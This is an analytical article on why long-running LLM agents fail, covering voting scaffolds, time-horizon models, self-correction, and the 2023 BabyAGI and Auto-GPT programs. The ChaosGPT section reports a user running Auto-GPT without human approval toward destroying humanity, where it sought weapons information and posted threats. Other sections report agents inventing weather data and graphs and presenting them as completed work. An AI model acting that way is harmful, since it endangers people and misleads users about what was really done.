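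The scaffold makes a fresh set of calls for every move. The prompt gives the rules, the position of the disks, the previous move and a strategy. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The model returns a move and the new position, and the scaffold keeps collecting replies until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has a single wrong rival, it wins with probability

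$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

If errors are independent and the error rate is 1 in 1,000, requiring a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of getting every move right, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The researchers saw about this error rate in shorter replies. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost rises only a little faster than the length of the task. This slow growth depends on giving each call a single step. When a call covers many steps, its replies rarely match exactly, and the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of steps per call.

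Meyerson and colleagues also had the scaffold discard replies that exceeded 750 tokens or broke the required format, because these tended to contain confused reasoning. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model, and required a lead of three votes. The system made every move correctly.

Even here, errors were not fully independent. Step 10,241 needed 18 rounds of voting. In sample replies that gave two different wrong answers, the model had read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, so it took disk 14 to be on top instead of disk 2. The right move eventually won, but Meyerson and colleagues warn that one step with an unusually high error rate can ruin a long task. Sinha and colleagues had much less success with voting. They gave a non-reasoning Gemma3 model enough votes to use as many tokens as written reasoning would have, but its performance improved only slightly. Voting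 makes a model more consistent at steps it can already do, but it can't replace a calculation that the model needs to write out.

The million-step result is limited because a person supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, and a few lines of ordinary code could have solved the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this, distinguishing *insight*, working out how to do something, from *execution*, and they deliberately tested only execution. In a preliminary experiment, they had the model itself break multiplication problems into simpler ones, voting on how to do so. It correctly multiplied all the tested pairs of five-digit numbers and about 95% of the six-digit pairs. That is a start on testing insight, though multiplication is much easier to divide into parts than most work.

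Isolating each step by discarding the history prevents old errors from causing new ones, but it also removes evidence that could help repair them. A call that receives only the current position has little chance of noticing that an earlier call went wrong. *LEAD* (2026) addresses what it calls the "no-recovery bottleneck" in long reasoning, and tests isolated steps on the Tower of Hanoi and on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two blocks of pieces.

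### Whether agents have a half-life

In ordinary work, it is rarely clear what counts as one step. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoided this problem by measuring tasks in human time, as the 50% time horizon does. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that human time. If $T_{50}$ is its 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

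$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

This has the same form as radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon should be $\ln 0.8 / \ln 0.5 \approx 0.322$ times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be about one seventieth of the 50% horizon.

Ord compared this model with results on 170 tasks from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. Judged by eye, it fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter. It predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, based on the 50% horizon of 59 minutes, and METR measured 15 minutes. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

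Claude Opus 4.5 fits the constant-failure-rate model less well. On METR's original set of tasks, it had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes if the failure rate is constant. METR measured 27 minutes, nearly eleven times shorter than the 50% horizon, while the model predicts a factor of about three. Other agents depart from the prediction in the same direction, but by less. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper on the method, reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

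Some of this could be noise. *The Autonomous Frontier* gives a confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5. Even the lower end implies an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, which is longer than the 27-minute figure, though that figure has a margin of error too. METR (2026) says that time horizons are not precise. Both horizons also come from the same fitted curve, so a few unexpected failures on short tasks can flatten it and sharply lower the 80% horizon.

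Another possible explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. An agent that misunderstands its instructions may fail early, while one that has got through the first hour probably has a workable approach. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted this view in February 2026 and gave up the constant rate. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted the curve

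$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if $\kappa = 1$ and falls over time if $\kappa$ is smaller. The estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. But $\kappa = 0.6$ would still give Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes. Ord had expected this model to have a lower, more human value, and he was puzzled when its estimate resembled those of other agents.

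He had already pointed out a different explanation in a footnote to his 2025 paper: some tasks may be harder than others per minute of human time. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 20 hours on the other half. Across all the tasks, its 50% horizon is about 118 minutes. If the failure rate were the same for all tasks, its 80% horizon would be about 38 minutes, but it is actually about 21. The failure rate is constant within each task, but it seems to fall with length because the successes on long tasks come mostly from the easier group.

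Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curve cannot establish whether an agent's failure rate stays constant or rises during a task. Whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, either a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates or tasks with rising failure rates could have produced the curve. Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information. An agent whose failures were mostly bad luck would often fail a task it had just completed, whereas if tasks differ greatly in difficulty, its attempts at any one task should mostly agree. Zhao cites a finding that METR's repeated attempts all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they had been independent.

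Zhao's own analysis of the repeated attempts found no clear sign, for any model, that the failure rate falls during a task. For the five strongest models in METR's original release, including Opus 4.5, it pointed to a rising rate, as compounding errors would produce. But that conclusion assumes, among other things, that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which the data can't confirm. In METR's newer release, the result depends on how researchers obtained the human times. The same pattern would also appear if difficulty for the agent rose much faster than the time humans need. Uneven difficulty combined with noise therefore seems a better explanation of the Opus 4.5 gap than a failure rate that falls as the agent works.

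Results for Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, also suggest that long tasks vary in difficulty for the agent. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, METR's tasks included 19 that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. A user who knows only that a task takes a person a full day can't predict well whether the agent can do it.

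### Self-correction with and without outside information

People finish long projects despite frequent mistakes because they notice and fix many of them. A model running in a loop can also review its own work, but *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that their scores sometimes fell when they tried. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) summarises that result as a drop on every benchmark. It also describes research in which models could not reliably find mistakes even in simple, unambiguous cases.

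A review can lower a model's accuracy because it may change right answers as well as wrong ones. If a model is right 80% of the time, and its review corrects 30% of its wrong answers but spoils 10% of its right ones, its accuracy falls to $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78$. The more accurate the model, the more reliable the review must be. At 99% accuracy, the review has to be 99 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one to keep accuracy from falling.

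An agent does better when it gets an outside signal that it has failed. In *Reflexion* (2023), the agent attempts a task and receives a score or a pass-or-fail signal. The model then writes a short account of what went wrong, and the scaffold adds it to the prompt for the next attempt. Over 12 rounds, this raised success on ALFWorld, the household game, by 22 percentage points over strong baselines. The gains were 20% on HotpotQA and up to 11% on HumanEval, a set of Python problems. But on a question-answering test like HotpotQA, the failure signal comes from an answer key, which doesn't exist when someone asks a real question.

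Both 2023 results concern older models. Newer reasoning models often revise their work before they reply, so it is now too broad to say that language models cannot correct themselves. However, an extra review helped little when Sinha and colleagues told models in 2025 to recheck the running total at every turn. Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, and some made arithmetic mistakes during the check. Gemma3 models that wrote out their steps improved at first, then did worse because the checks used up the context window sooner. It seems that a model can learn to ignore its old mistakes without getting much better at finding them.

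METR saw a similar pattern in real agent runs. In a 2025 paper, it reported that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than a GPT-4 model from 2023, which tended to repeat failed actions more often. The newer models still had trouble in environments that gave no clear feedback or required them to seek out information on their own.

### Which tasks offer an external check

An external check can be cheaper than voting. Suppose a check catches a share $c$ of the errors, never rejects correct work, and lets the agent try again after each error it catches. If the attempts are independent, the chance of getting a step right becomes

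$$p_{\text{check}} = \frac{p}{1 - (1-p)c}.$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $c = 0.9$, this is about 0.999. The chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%, with only about one extra attempt. The gain is smaller if the model keeps making the same mistake, but the check at least prevents the scaffold from accepting it.

How much of this benefit an agent can get depends on the work.

| Task | Available check | What it can miss |
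|---|---|---|
| Writing a program | Running it against tests | Faults that the tests don't cover |
| Proving a theorem in a formal language | A proof-checking program | A formal statement that differs from the intended theorem |
| Ordering a product | The shop's confirmation | A successful order for the wrong product |
| Researching a market | Comparing figures with their sources | Important facts left out, or poor judgment |
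| Choosing a business strategy | Results months later | Mistakes that are costly to undo by then |

Errors are unusually easy to correct in programming because an agent can test its work within seconds and undo most changes. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that agents have completed some very well-specified software projects, such as a browser and a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the measured time horizons would suggest. An agent building a compiler can test it on existing programs at every stage, so it can find and fix early mistakes along the way.

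Checks help less when an action is hard to reverse. An agent that emails the wrong customer may notice the mistake immediately but be unable to undo it. A second model can review the message before it is sent, but it may make the same mistake as the first. A person can also review it, but then has to stay involved. For open-ended goals, a scaffold can check parts of the work, such as whether a link opens or a column of figures adds up, but it has no comparable way to check whether the agent chose the right parts to work on.

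## The self-prompting systems of 2023 and what their users reported

The two best-known self-prompting programs of 2023, BabyAGI and Auto-GPT, invited users to set open-ended goals, which are the hardest kind to check. On 28 March, Yohei Nakajima, a partner at a venture capital firm in Seattle, described on Twitter the program that became BabyAGI. Two days later Toran Bruce Richards, a software developer in Edinburgh, released Auto-GPT.

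Kahn (2023) reports in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* that Nakajima had noticed people using ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder" that came up with business ideas, wrote plans and drafted marketing material. He wanted to automate the whole process so that GPT-4 would run a company by itself. A friend who saw the prototype called it "babyAGI", and Nakajima then realised that it would work better as a general manager of tasks than as a founder. He announced it with what looked like a research paper, *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications*. GPT-4 had written the text from the program's code, so the paper's claim that the agent performs many kinds of task is not a test result.

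Nakajima soon published a version with only 105 lines of working code. According to its introductory notes, kept in a copy of *babyagi*, he did not mean to imply that it was a general intelligence. Richards made a bolder claim. In the tweet accompanying his demonstration video, he wrote, "You can now give the AI whatever task you like!" Soter reproduced the tweet in a newsletter.

### BabyAGI's three prompts

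BabyAGI keeps a list of tasks and sends the model three different prompts in turn. One has it do the first task on the list, another has it create new tasks in light of the result, and the last has it put the list in order. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide*, which rebuilds the program with a popular toolkit for linking prompts together, contains essentially this loop:

```
tasks = ["Make a todo list"]
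repeat forever:
    task   = take the first item from tasks
    past   = search_memory(objective)
    result = model("do this task", objective, past, task)
    save result in memory
    new    = model("create new tasks", objective, task, result, tasks)
    tasks  = model("reorder, remove nothing", objective, tasks + new)
```

The memory is a *vector database*. Software turns each stored text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A search does the same to the query and returns the stored texts whose numbers are closest. Nakajima used a commercial service called Pinecone.

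In one sample run, LangChain gave the program the objective of writing a weather report for San Francisco. The table shows its second cycle.

| Call | What the model receives | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task | The objective, the names of finished tasks, and the task of gathering data on the day's temperature range | A statement that it has gathered the data and the range is 55 to 68°F |
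| Create tasks | The objective, the task, that result, and the four tasks still waiting | Five more tasks, such as calculating the average temperature and comparing the range with the historical average |
| Reorder | The objective and all nine tasks | The nine tasks in a new order, with publishing the report last |

This version made up the temperatures because it couldn't look anything up. LangChain says that BabyAGI can "generate and pretend to execute tasks". Kahn also notes that Nakajima's original version didn't act on its answers, though other developers soon built versions that took actions online.

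### Auto-GPT's single prompt

Auto-GPT puts nearly everything into one prompt. *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a post by a developer who ran the prompt by hand through GPT-4, includes a sample. It begins by telling the model that it is Story-GPT, an AI that writes stories, and that its goal is to write a short story about flowers. The model must make every decision without seeking help from the user. Its short-term memory holds only about 4,000 words, so the prompt instructs it to save important information to files immediately. The prompt then lists the permitted commands, which include searching the web, reading a page and writing a file.

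The last part of the prompt, which *AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023) reproduces, tells the model to criticise its own behaviour, reflect on past decisions and finish in as few steps as possible, and sets the format of the reply. *Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023) prints one reply from VueGPT, an agent whose job was to build a to-do list website with Vue, a toolkit for web pages.

| Part of the reply | Content |
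|---|---|
| Thoughts | Check whether Vue has an update, and otherwise start on the website |
| Reasoning | The latest stable version will have the newest features and corrections |
| Plan | Check for updates, install any, then build the website |
| Criticism | None |
| Command | Search Google for "VueJS latest version update" |

The program then waited for the user, who could approve the command, approve several steps in advance, type feedback or quit. After approval it ran the search, added the result to the next prompt and called the model again.

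The model writes its reasoning before the command, so the reasoning can influence the choice. An early draft of the prompt put the command first, so the model chose an action before explaining it. The criticism is less useful than its place in the format suggests, because the model writes it in the same call as the plan, with no new information, and models of that period were poor at correcting themselves under those conditions. Here the model found nothing to criticise in a plan that started by looking for updates to software it had not yet used.

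By default, a person saw every command before Auto-GPT ran it, so the program was not autonomous. A setting called continuous mode removed that step. The notes that accompany *Auto-GPT* recommend against this mode and warn that it might make the program run forever or do things the user would not have authorised.

### The price of a run

OpenAI charged $0.03 per 1,000 prompt tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens for GPT-4. Xiao calculated the cost of an Auto-GPT step that fills the 8,000-token context window, with 80% of the tokens in the prompt.

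| | Tokens | Price per 1,000 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 6,400 | $0.03 | $0.192 |
| Written | 1,600 | $0.06 | $0.096 |
| One step | 8,000 | | $0.288 |
| Fifty steps | 400,000 | | $14.40 |

Two thirds of the money goes on reading, because the program resends the instructions and recent history with every call.

The $14.40 figure is closer to an upper estimate than to a typical bill. It uses Xiao's estimate of fifty steps for a small task, but it assumes that every step fills the window completely, which few would have done. At 3,000 tokens in and 400 out per step, fifty steps would cost $5.70. byteXD, a programming tutorial site, reports spending $1.59 in a week of light use, while Auto-GPT's developers put the cost of a full day of development at up to $20. The serious expense came from runs that nobody stopped. Xiao estimated that a GPT-4 call took about ten seconds, so eight hours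 of uninterrupted full-size calls would cost roughly $830. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Kahn that accidental bills were the most immediate risk of these programs.

Xiao also objected that Auto-GPT could not reuse its work. Someone who paid $14.40 for an agent to find a Christmas recipe would have to pay the same again for a Thanksgiving recipe, because Auto-GPT could not save a successful series of steps as a procedure with one word to change. A person who had done the first search would find the second one easier. Auto-GPT did save text from earlier steps, but it did not distinguish a record of what had happened from a method worth repeating.

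### Research systems from the same weeks

Academic groups published related designs at almost the same time. In HuggingGPT, by Shen and colleagues, ChatGPT splits a request into tasks, chooses a specialised model for each from the Hugging Face website, and writes an answer from their results. For example, a user might ask it to identify the objects in a photograph and read a description of them aloud. ChatGPT plans the tasks only once, so the system stops when they are done, whereas BabyAGI keeps adding tasks to its list.

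Generative Agents, by Park and colleagues, put 25 characters into a small simulated town. Each had a record of its experiences, and the software retrieved entries according to how recent, important and relevant they were. The model periodically drew general conclusions from these memories and wrote plans for the day. When the researchers gave one character the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party, other characters spread the invitation and some of them turned up. Human judges found the characters' interview answers more believable with the full design than when parts of the memory, reflection and planning were removed.

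That comparison kept the underlying model fixed, so it is better evidence about the scaffold than anything BabyAGI's or Auto-GPT's users reported. But it measured how believable the characters were, and a character can misremember a conversation and still be believable. The result therefore doesn't show that the scaffold would prevent errors that make an agent fail at its task, such as misremembering a price.

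### What users achieved

Xiao reports that Auto-GPT gained 44,000 stars, which work like public bookmarks, in seven days on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to Kahn, people posted videos of BabyAGI looking for sales prospects for a business, others had Auto-GPT research products and prepare for podcasts, and several used such programs to write, test and debug software. Arize's *What Is BabyAGI?*, an interview with Nakajima, mentions browser-based versions and uses in role-playing games.

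These accounts show that the programs sometimes produced something their users liked, but give almost no indication of how often. If 10,000 people each tried one task and 2% of the attempts worked, there would still be 200 successes to film. A video also doesn't show how many earlier attempts failed, how much the user corrected, or whether the sales prospects ever bought anything. A selection of the best runs couldn't show which jobs the agents suited or how robust they would be across the many unusual tasks the public would give them, which the investor Nathan Benaich told Kahn were the things that mattered.

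Auto-GPT's developers seem to have had little evidence of commercial success. They warned that it might not do well in complex business settings and added, "if it actually does, please share your results!"

Accounts of failure are selective too, since frustrated users have a reason to complain. Xiao's evidence that the program got stuck came largely from tweets, and he was writing on the blog of Jina AI, a company that sells search software. Many disappointing runs may not have used GPT-4. BabyAGI used the weaker GPT-3.5 by default, and Auto-GPT had a mode for people without access to GPT-4 through OpenAI's API.

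### A run that kept going after the report was ready

Printed records of whole runs are more informative than users' summaries because they show where things went wrong. LangChain's *BabyAGI* includes ten steps of a run in which a version that could search the web was told to write a short weather report for San Francisco. LangChain's code doesn't specify which OpenAI model it called, so the run may not have tested GPT-4.

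| Step | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make a to-do list | Sunny, 70°F, light winds, low humidity, and similar weather for the next few days |
| 2 | Find the forecast temperatures | 63, 65, 71, 73 and 66°F |
| 3 | Find the forecast wind speed | West winds of 10 to 20 mph, with gusts up to 35 mph |
| 4 | Research average precipitation in the past week | A "forecast" of 7-hour rain and snow with 24-hour rain accumulation |
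| 5 | Research average wind speed over the past month | 3.2 metres per second |
| 6 | Find forecast temperature, wind and humidity | Mostly sunny, high near 64°F, humidity around 50% |
| 7 | Find forecast precipitation | The text from step 4 again, now with a mention of radar maps |
| 8 | Draw a graph of the past week | The words "a graph showing" and a description of the data |
| 9 | Draw a graph of the forecast | A statement that the figures can be seen in the graph |
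| 10 | Research average wind speed over the past month | 2.7 metres per second |

At step 1, the model wrote a usable weather report instead of the to-do list it was supposed to make. The next nine steps added some forecasts, a few doubtful facts and references to two graphs that did not exist. LangChain's similar example without a search tool never got a real temperature. Search therefore looks more valuable than the self-made task list, although one run of each is a very small comparison. The version with search also had a ReAct loop inside the step that carried out tasks, so a simple loop with a search tool produced the useful output, while the more ambitious loop around it kept running to no purpose.

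**No sense of when to stop.** Nothing in BabyAGI's loop compares the results with the objective. The reordering prompt even contains the instruction "Do not remove any tasks", so the model could not clear the list when the work was done. If each cycle finishes one task and adds $m$ new ones, the number waiting after $n$ cycles is

$$1 + n(m-1).$$

The earlier run, in which the model invented a range of 55 to 68°F, fits this with $m = 5$, since it had five tasks waiting after one cycle and nine after two. The scaffold caused the problem, so a better model following the same instructions would have had it too. Auto-GPT let the model declare that it had finished, but stopping at the right time then depended on the model's judgment. A person watching the ten-step run would have stopped it after the first step.

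**Repeated subtasks.** The same question appears at steps 5 and 10, with different answers. In LangChain's Python version, the prompt for creating tasks lists the unfinished ones with an instruction not to duplicate them, but it omits all tasks completed before the latest one. The model can therefore propose a completed task again. If the version with search used the same prompt, this omission explains the repetition without any fault in the model's reasoning. The model was at fault, however, when it proposed several versions of the same comparison even though the prompt listed the existing ones.

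Auto-GPT's loops are harder to explain. Xiao blamed a narrow set of commands and GPT-4's limited ability to divide a problem into parts that those commands could solve. Missing commands alone need not cause a loop, because an agent can report that it is unable to continue. But the prompt included an instruction not to seek help, which discouraged that response even when a task was impossible. Memory probably made the loops worse, because the stored text most similar to a failed search is likely to be an earlier attempt at the same search, and putting it back in the prompt can encourage another attempt.

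All three of BabyAGI's prompts included the objective, but in the ten-step run, no version of the task list included writing the report. The model had produced tasks about weather and kept elaborating on them. It also changed tasks it was only supposed to reorder, turning a question about wind over the past week into one about the past month. In several cycles the reordered list broke off mid-line, apparently because the reply had reached a length limit. The program replaced its old list with whatever the model returned, so any tasks beyond that point were lost. Ordinary code could have stored the list and used the model only to choose the order.

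In the run without search, the program put the model's invented range of 55 to 68 degrees into the prompt for creating tasks, which led to more tasks based on it. The program also stored the range as completed work. The model was mostly at fault, since it could have replied that it had no weather data. But the scaffold's prompt required a result without providing any means of getting one, and the program accepted any text as success. The problem with the graphs had the same combination of causes. The agent had a search tool and a tool for making to-do lists, neither of which can draw, and a check for an image file would have exposed the problem immediately.

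The "rain and snow" at steps 4 and 7 is a different kind of error. Snow is unlikely in San Francisco, especially under mostly sunny skies. The phrase reads like a website's description of its features, which the search tool probably returned and the model treated as a forecast. Real information helps an agent only if the model can tell whether it answers the question.

In the Python version, the search for past work always uses the overall objective as its query, whatever the current task is, and returns the names of earlier tasks without their results. After the model had invented the range of 55 to 68°F, its next step gave a range of 60 to 70°F. The prompt for that step could include the name of the task that had gathered the temperatures but not the temperatures themselves, so even a perfect model could not have reused them.

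Auto-GPT retrieved the text of earlier steps, and its prompt included advice to think about similar events as a way to remember something. That advice makes sense if the search depends on what the model has just written. But text with similar wording isn't always useful. A note about one supplier's prices may resemble a question about another supplier closely enough to be added to the prompt, and the similarity score doesn't show that the note is irrelevant.

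Some of these faults could be fixed with a few lines of code, which supports the view that the first scaffolds were far from the best possible for the models of the time. The developer who ran Auto-GPT's prompt by hand found several bugs and missing commands, and spent as much time repairing the prompt as using it. But such fixes would not have enabled the models to notice an absurd answer, judge whether work was finished or choose relevant tasks. In an ordinary chat the user makes those judgments, and the 2023 programs made it easy to leave the user out before the model could make them itself.

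### ChaosGPT

The most notorious use of Auto-GPT was ChaosGPT, which an anonymous user set up in April 2023 with goals that included destroying humanity. The user ran it in continuous mode and published recordings. It searched the web for information about powerful weapons and posted threatening messages on Twitter. It also tried to enlist a GPT-3.5 subagent, which refused. There is no sign that it came close to doing serious damage.

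ChaosGPT had the same weaknesses as agents with harmless goals. It could find an article about a weapon, which is an easy subtask, but it had no workable way to get from there to its goal. ChaosGPT was also a performance for an audience, and a person chose its goals and the recordings, so it is no evidence that a self-prompting model would adopt such aims without being told to. It did show that a user could give an agent a destructive goal in ordinary words and that the main model would work on it, even though the subagent would not.

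### What became of the projects

Nakajima began changing the loop almost immediately. Taskade, a maker of productivity software, reports that his BabyBeeAGI, released in late April 2023, could stop once it had completed its task. E2B's directory of agents describes a later version that creates its tasks only once and records how they depend on each other, so that each step receives the relevant results. These changes address the endless list and the faulty memory. They also make the program less self-prompting, because it follows a fixed plan after the first call.

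In September 2024 Nakajima archived the original program and gave its name to a new one. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, preserves his explanation that trying to extend the original had persuaded him to start from the simplest program that could extend itself. The new BabyAGI checks whether it already has a function that meets the user's request. If it doesn't, it writes one in parts that later requests can reuse. This addresses Xiao's complaint about paying twice for almost the same recipe. The program remains experimental, and on its package page, *BabyAGI*, Nakajima warns that the self-building features may not work as intended and that he maintains the project alone on nights and weekends. What's Trending in AI's *BabyAGI*, an automated tracker, dates the last change to the code to January 2026 and lists about 22,300 stars, only about 850 more than Ecosyste.ms had recorded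 in 2025.

Auto-GPT's developers also rebuilt their program. By June 2023 they had temporarily removed its external vector databases, according to an update to *Giving Auto-GPT Long-Term Memory with Weaviate* (Shorten and Hwang, 2023). Xiao had argued in April that these databases were unnecessary, since ordinary code could search 10,000 stored items in under a second while each GPT-4 call took ten seconds. The notes for version 0.4.3 describe further work on the new structure and the removal of several commands that the developers considered redundant or better suited to optional add-ons.

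In September 2024 the team reorganised the *AutoGPT* repository around a new product, the AutoGPT Platform, and moved the original agent to a folder named "classic". The platform lets users build an agent by connecting ready-made blocks, each of which performs one action. Users therefore decide in advance how to divide the work into steps, a decision the 2023 program left to GPT-4.

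## Benchmark scores of self-prompting agents from 2023 to 2026

During 2023, researchers began testing self-prompting agents on fixed sets of tasks with known right answers. Users' stories about Auto-GPT could not show how often GPT-4 made good decisions when the program relied on it to make them. Some of the 2023 tests are still in use, so the first agents can be compared with their successors.

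### Auto-GPT on GAIA

GAIA was the broadest of the early tests, with 466 questions that people find easy but tedious. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) wrote the questions with paid annotators, and each has a single short answer that does not appear on the web in plain text. One question asks how many patients a 2018 clinical trial on acne enrolled, according to the website of the US National Institutes of Health. Its annotator needed eight steps and eight minutes to find the answer, 90. Level 1 questions generally need at most one tool, Level 2 questions need several tools and roughly five to ten steps, and Level 3 questions can need any number of tools and steps. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the stored one almost exactly.

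| | Level 1 (146 questions) | Level 2 (245) | Level 3 (75) | Minutes per Level 1 question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 6.8 |
| GPT-4 with plugins chosen by a person | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 0.65 |
| Auto-GPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo alone | 13.0% | 5.5% | 0% | 0.24 |
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.19 |
| First page of search results | 7.4% | 0% | 0% | 7.4 |

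Mialon and colleagues write that Auto-GPT's results were disappointing compared with GPT-4 alone, even at Level 1, but their own table shows Auto-GPT ahead at Level 1 and behind at Level 2. Over all 466 questions, the percentages work out to about 22 correct answers for Auto-GPT, 20 for GPT-4 alone and 32 for the newer GPT-4 Turbo. Auto-GPT could search the web and GPT-4 alone could not, so the self-prompting loop and its tools together added only about two correct answers. Auto-GPT also took 40 times as long as GPT-4 alone on a Level 1 question.

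GPT-4 did much better with plugins, add-ons that let ChatGPT browse the web, read documents or do calculations, and got about 68 questions right. ChatGPT also used these tools in a loop. When one question asked for the colour of the object that hid James Bond at the end of *Goldfinger*, GPT-4 searched for the "object", read the results, and searched again for the "parachute". The scores of 68 and 22 therefore both came from loops around GPT-4, one of which had a person's help.

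ChatGPT's users had to pick either a mode that ran code and read files or up to three outside plugins, so the researchers chose GPT-4's tools by guessing which abilities each question needed. This solved part of the problem for GPT-4, because the researchers had already worked out whether the answer was in a spreadsheet or on a website. Auto-GPT had to work this out itself, and a bad choice could lead to a long series of useless steps.

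This probably explains some of the gap, but the test can't show how much, because the plugins were different tools from Auto-GPT's own commands, and a poor browser would lower the score just as a poor choice of tool would. Mialon and colleagues suggest that Auto-GPT's prompts and settings may also have led GPT-4 to give worse answers. They treat the plugin score as an estimate of what GPT-4 could do with ideal tool selection, since plugins kept changing or disappearing and nobody could repeat the test exactly.

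The human scores are slightly inflated because they come from people who checked the questions, and they exclude any question where neither checker matched the writer's answer. Lowering them by a few points would barely change the gap at Level 2, where Auto-GPT answered only one question correctly.

### Changing the model inside Auto-GPT

In *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, Yang, Yue and He (2023) ran Auto-GPT with several underlying models on two simulated tasks. In WebShop, a mock online shop with 1.18 million products from Amazon, the agent must buy an item that matches a description, including its options and price. ALFWorld is the household game that Yao and colleagues had used to test ReAct. Yang, Yue and He used 134 household games but only 50 shopping tasks, to save money.

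In another test, a smaller model trained on demonstrations of the same kind of task suggested the next action at each step. The scaffold put the suggestion in the language model's prompt and instructed the model to use its own judgment.

| Underlying model | WebShop | WebShop with a suggestion | ALFWorld | ALFWorld with a suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 24% | 30% | 48.5% | 51.5% |
| Claude | 14% | 24% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
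| GPT-3.5 | 12% | 20% | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| Vicuna, a small open model | 0% | not tested | 0% | not tested |

By itself, the smaller trained model scored 22.7% on WebShop and 30.6% on ALFWorld. Yang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 outperformed it on both, but on WebShop the lead is less than one purchase out of 50. A suggestion also helped GPT-4 only slightly, adding three purchases and four of ALFWorld's household games. With the same scaffold, GPT-3.5 completed 10 household games and GPT-4 completed 65, a difference far too large to be noise. Vicuna scored nothing because it could not write its commands in the required format.

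Suggestions helped only if the model could judge them. GPT-4 rejected them most often, following about 55% in the shop. GPT-3.5 improved there with good suggestions, but random ones halved its success rate to 6%. In the household games, GPT-3.5's score fell from 10 to 4 even with suggestions from the trained model, which was very good at some types of game and poor at others.

ReAct with the older PaLM-540B reached 71% in the household games with its best set of examples, and Auto-GPT scored lower even with GPT-4. ReAct's prompt included complete worked solutions, while Auto-GPT's had only one to three examples of how to use the commands. Human-written solutions in the prompt may have helped more than a better model, which fits the later criticism that ReAct's gains came from examples closely resembling the task.

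One common measure gives partial credit for products that nearly match, which makes Auto-GPT look worse than it would be for a real shopper. The trained model earned this credit because it always bought something. Auto-GPT with GPT-4 made a purchase in 68% of tasks, and 35% of those purchases were completely right. Someone spending their own money might prefer an agent that sometimes buys nothing rather than the wrong product.

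### Voyager and its library of skills

Auto-GPT could not save a successful method for reuse. Wang and colleagues (2023) built an agent that could, and tested it in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make increasingly advanced tools. In *Voyager*, they describe a scaffold around GPT-4 with three additions to the simple loop:

1. GPT-4 proposes the next goal, based on what the character has and where it is.
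2. GPT-4 writes a program to reach the goal. The scaffold runs the program, returns any errors and changes in the game, and asks for a corrected version. A separate GPT-4 call decides whether the goal has been met.
3. The scaffold stores each successful program in a library and retrieves similar ones for later goals, so a program for making a pickaxe can call an earlier one for collecting wood.

The table shows how many rounds of prompting the agents needed on average to make each type of tool, over three runs.

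| | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-GPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | never |
| Voyager without the library | 7 | 9 | 29 | never |
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102, in one run of three |

Auto-GPT, a simple loop, reached iron tools in all three runs, but Voyager got there more than six times as fast and found 3.3 times as many different items. Voyager's library made almost no difference for the first two tools. It helped later, when new programs could build on old ones, and without it Voyager later found few new items. With the finished library, Auto-GPT completed some tasks in a new world that it had always failed before.

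The feedback contributed even more than the library. Voyager found 73% fewer items without the call that judged success. GPT-4 was still judging its own work in that call, but it had access to the character's possessions, so it could check whether they included a pickaxe, for example. Self-criticism in Auto-GPT's single prompt lacked this kind of outside information.

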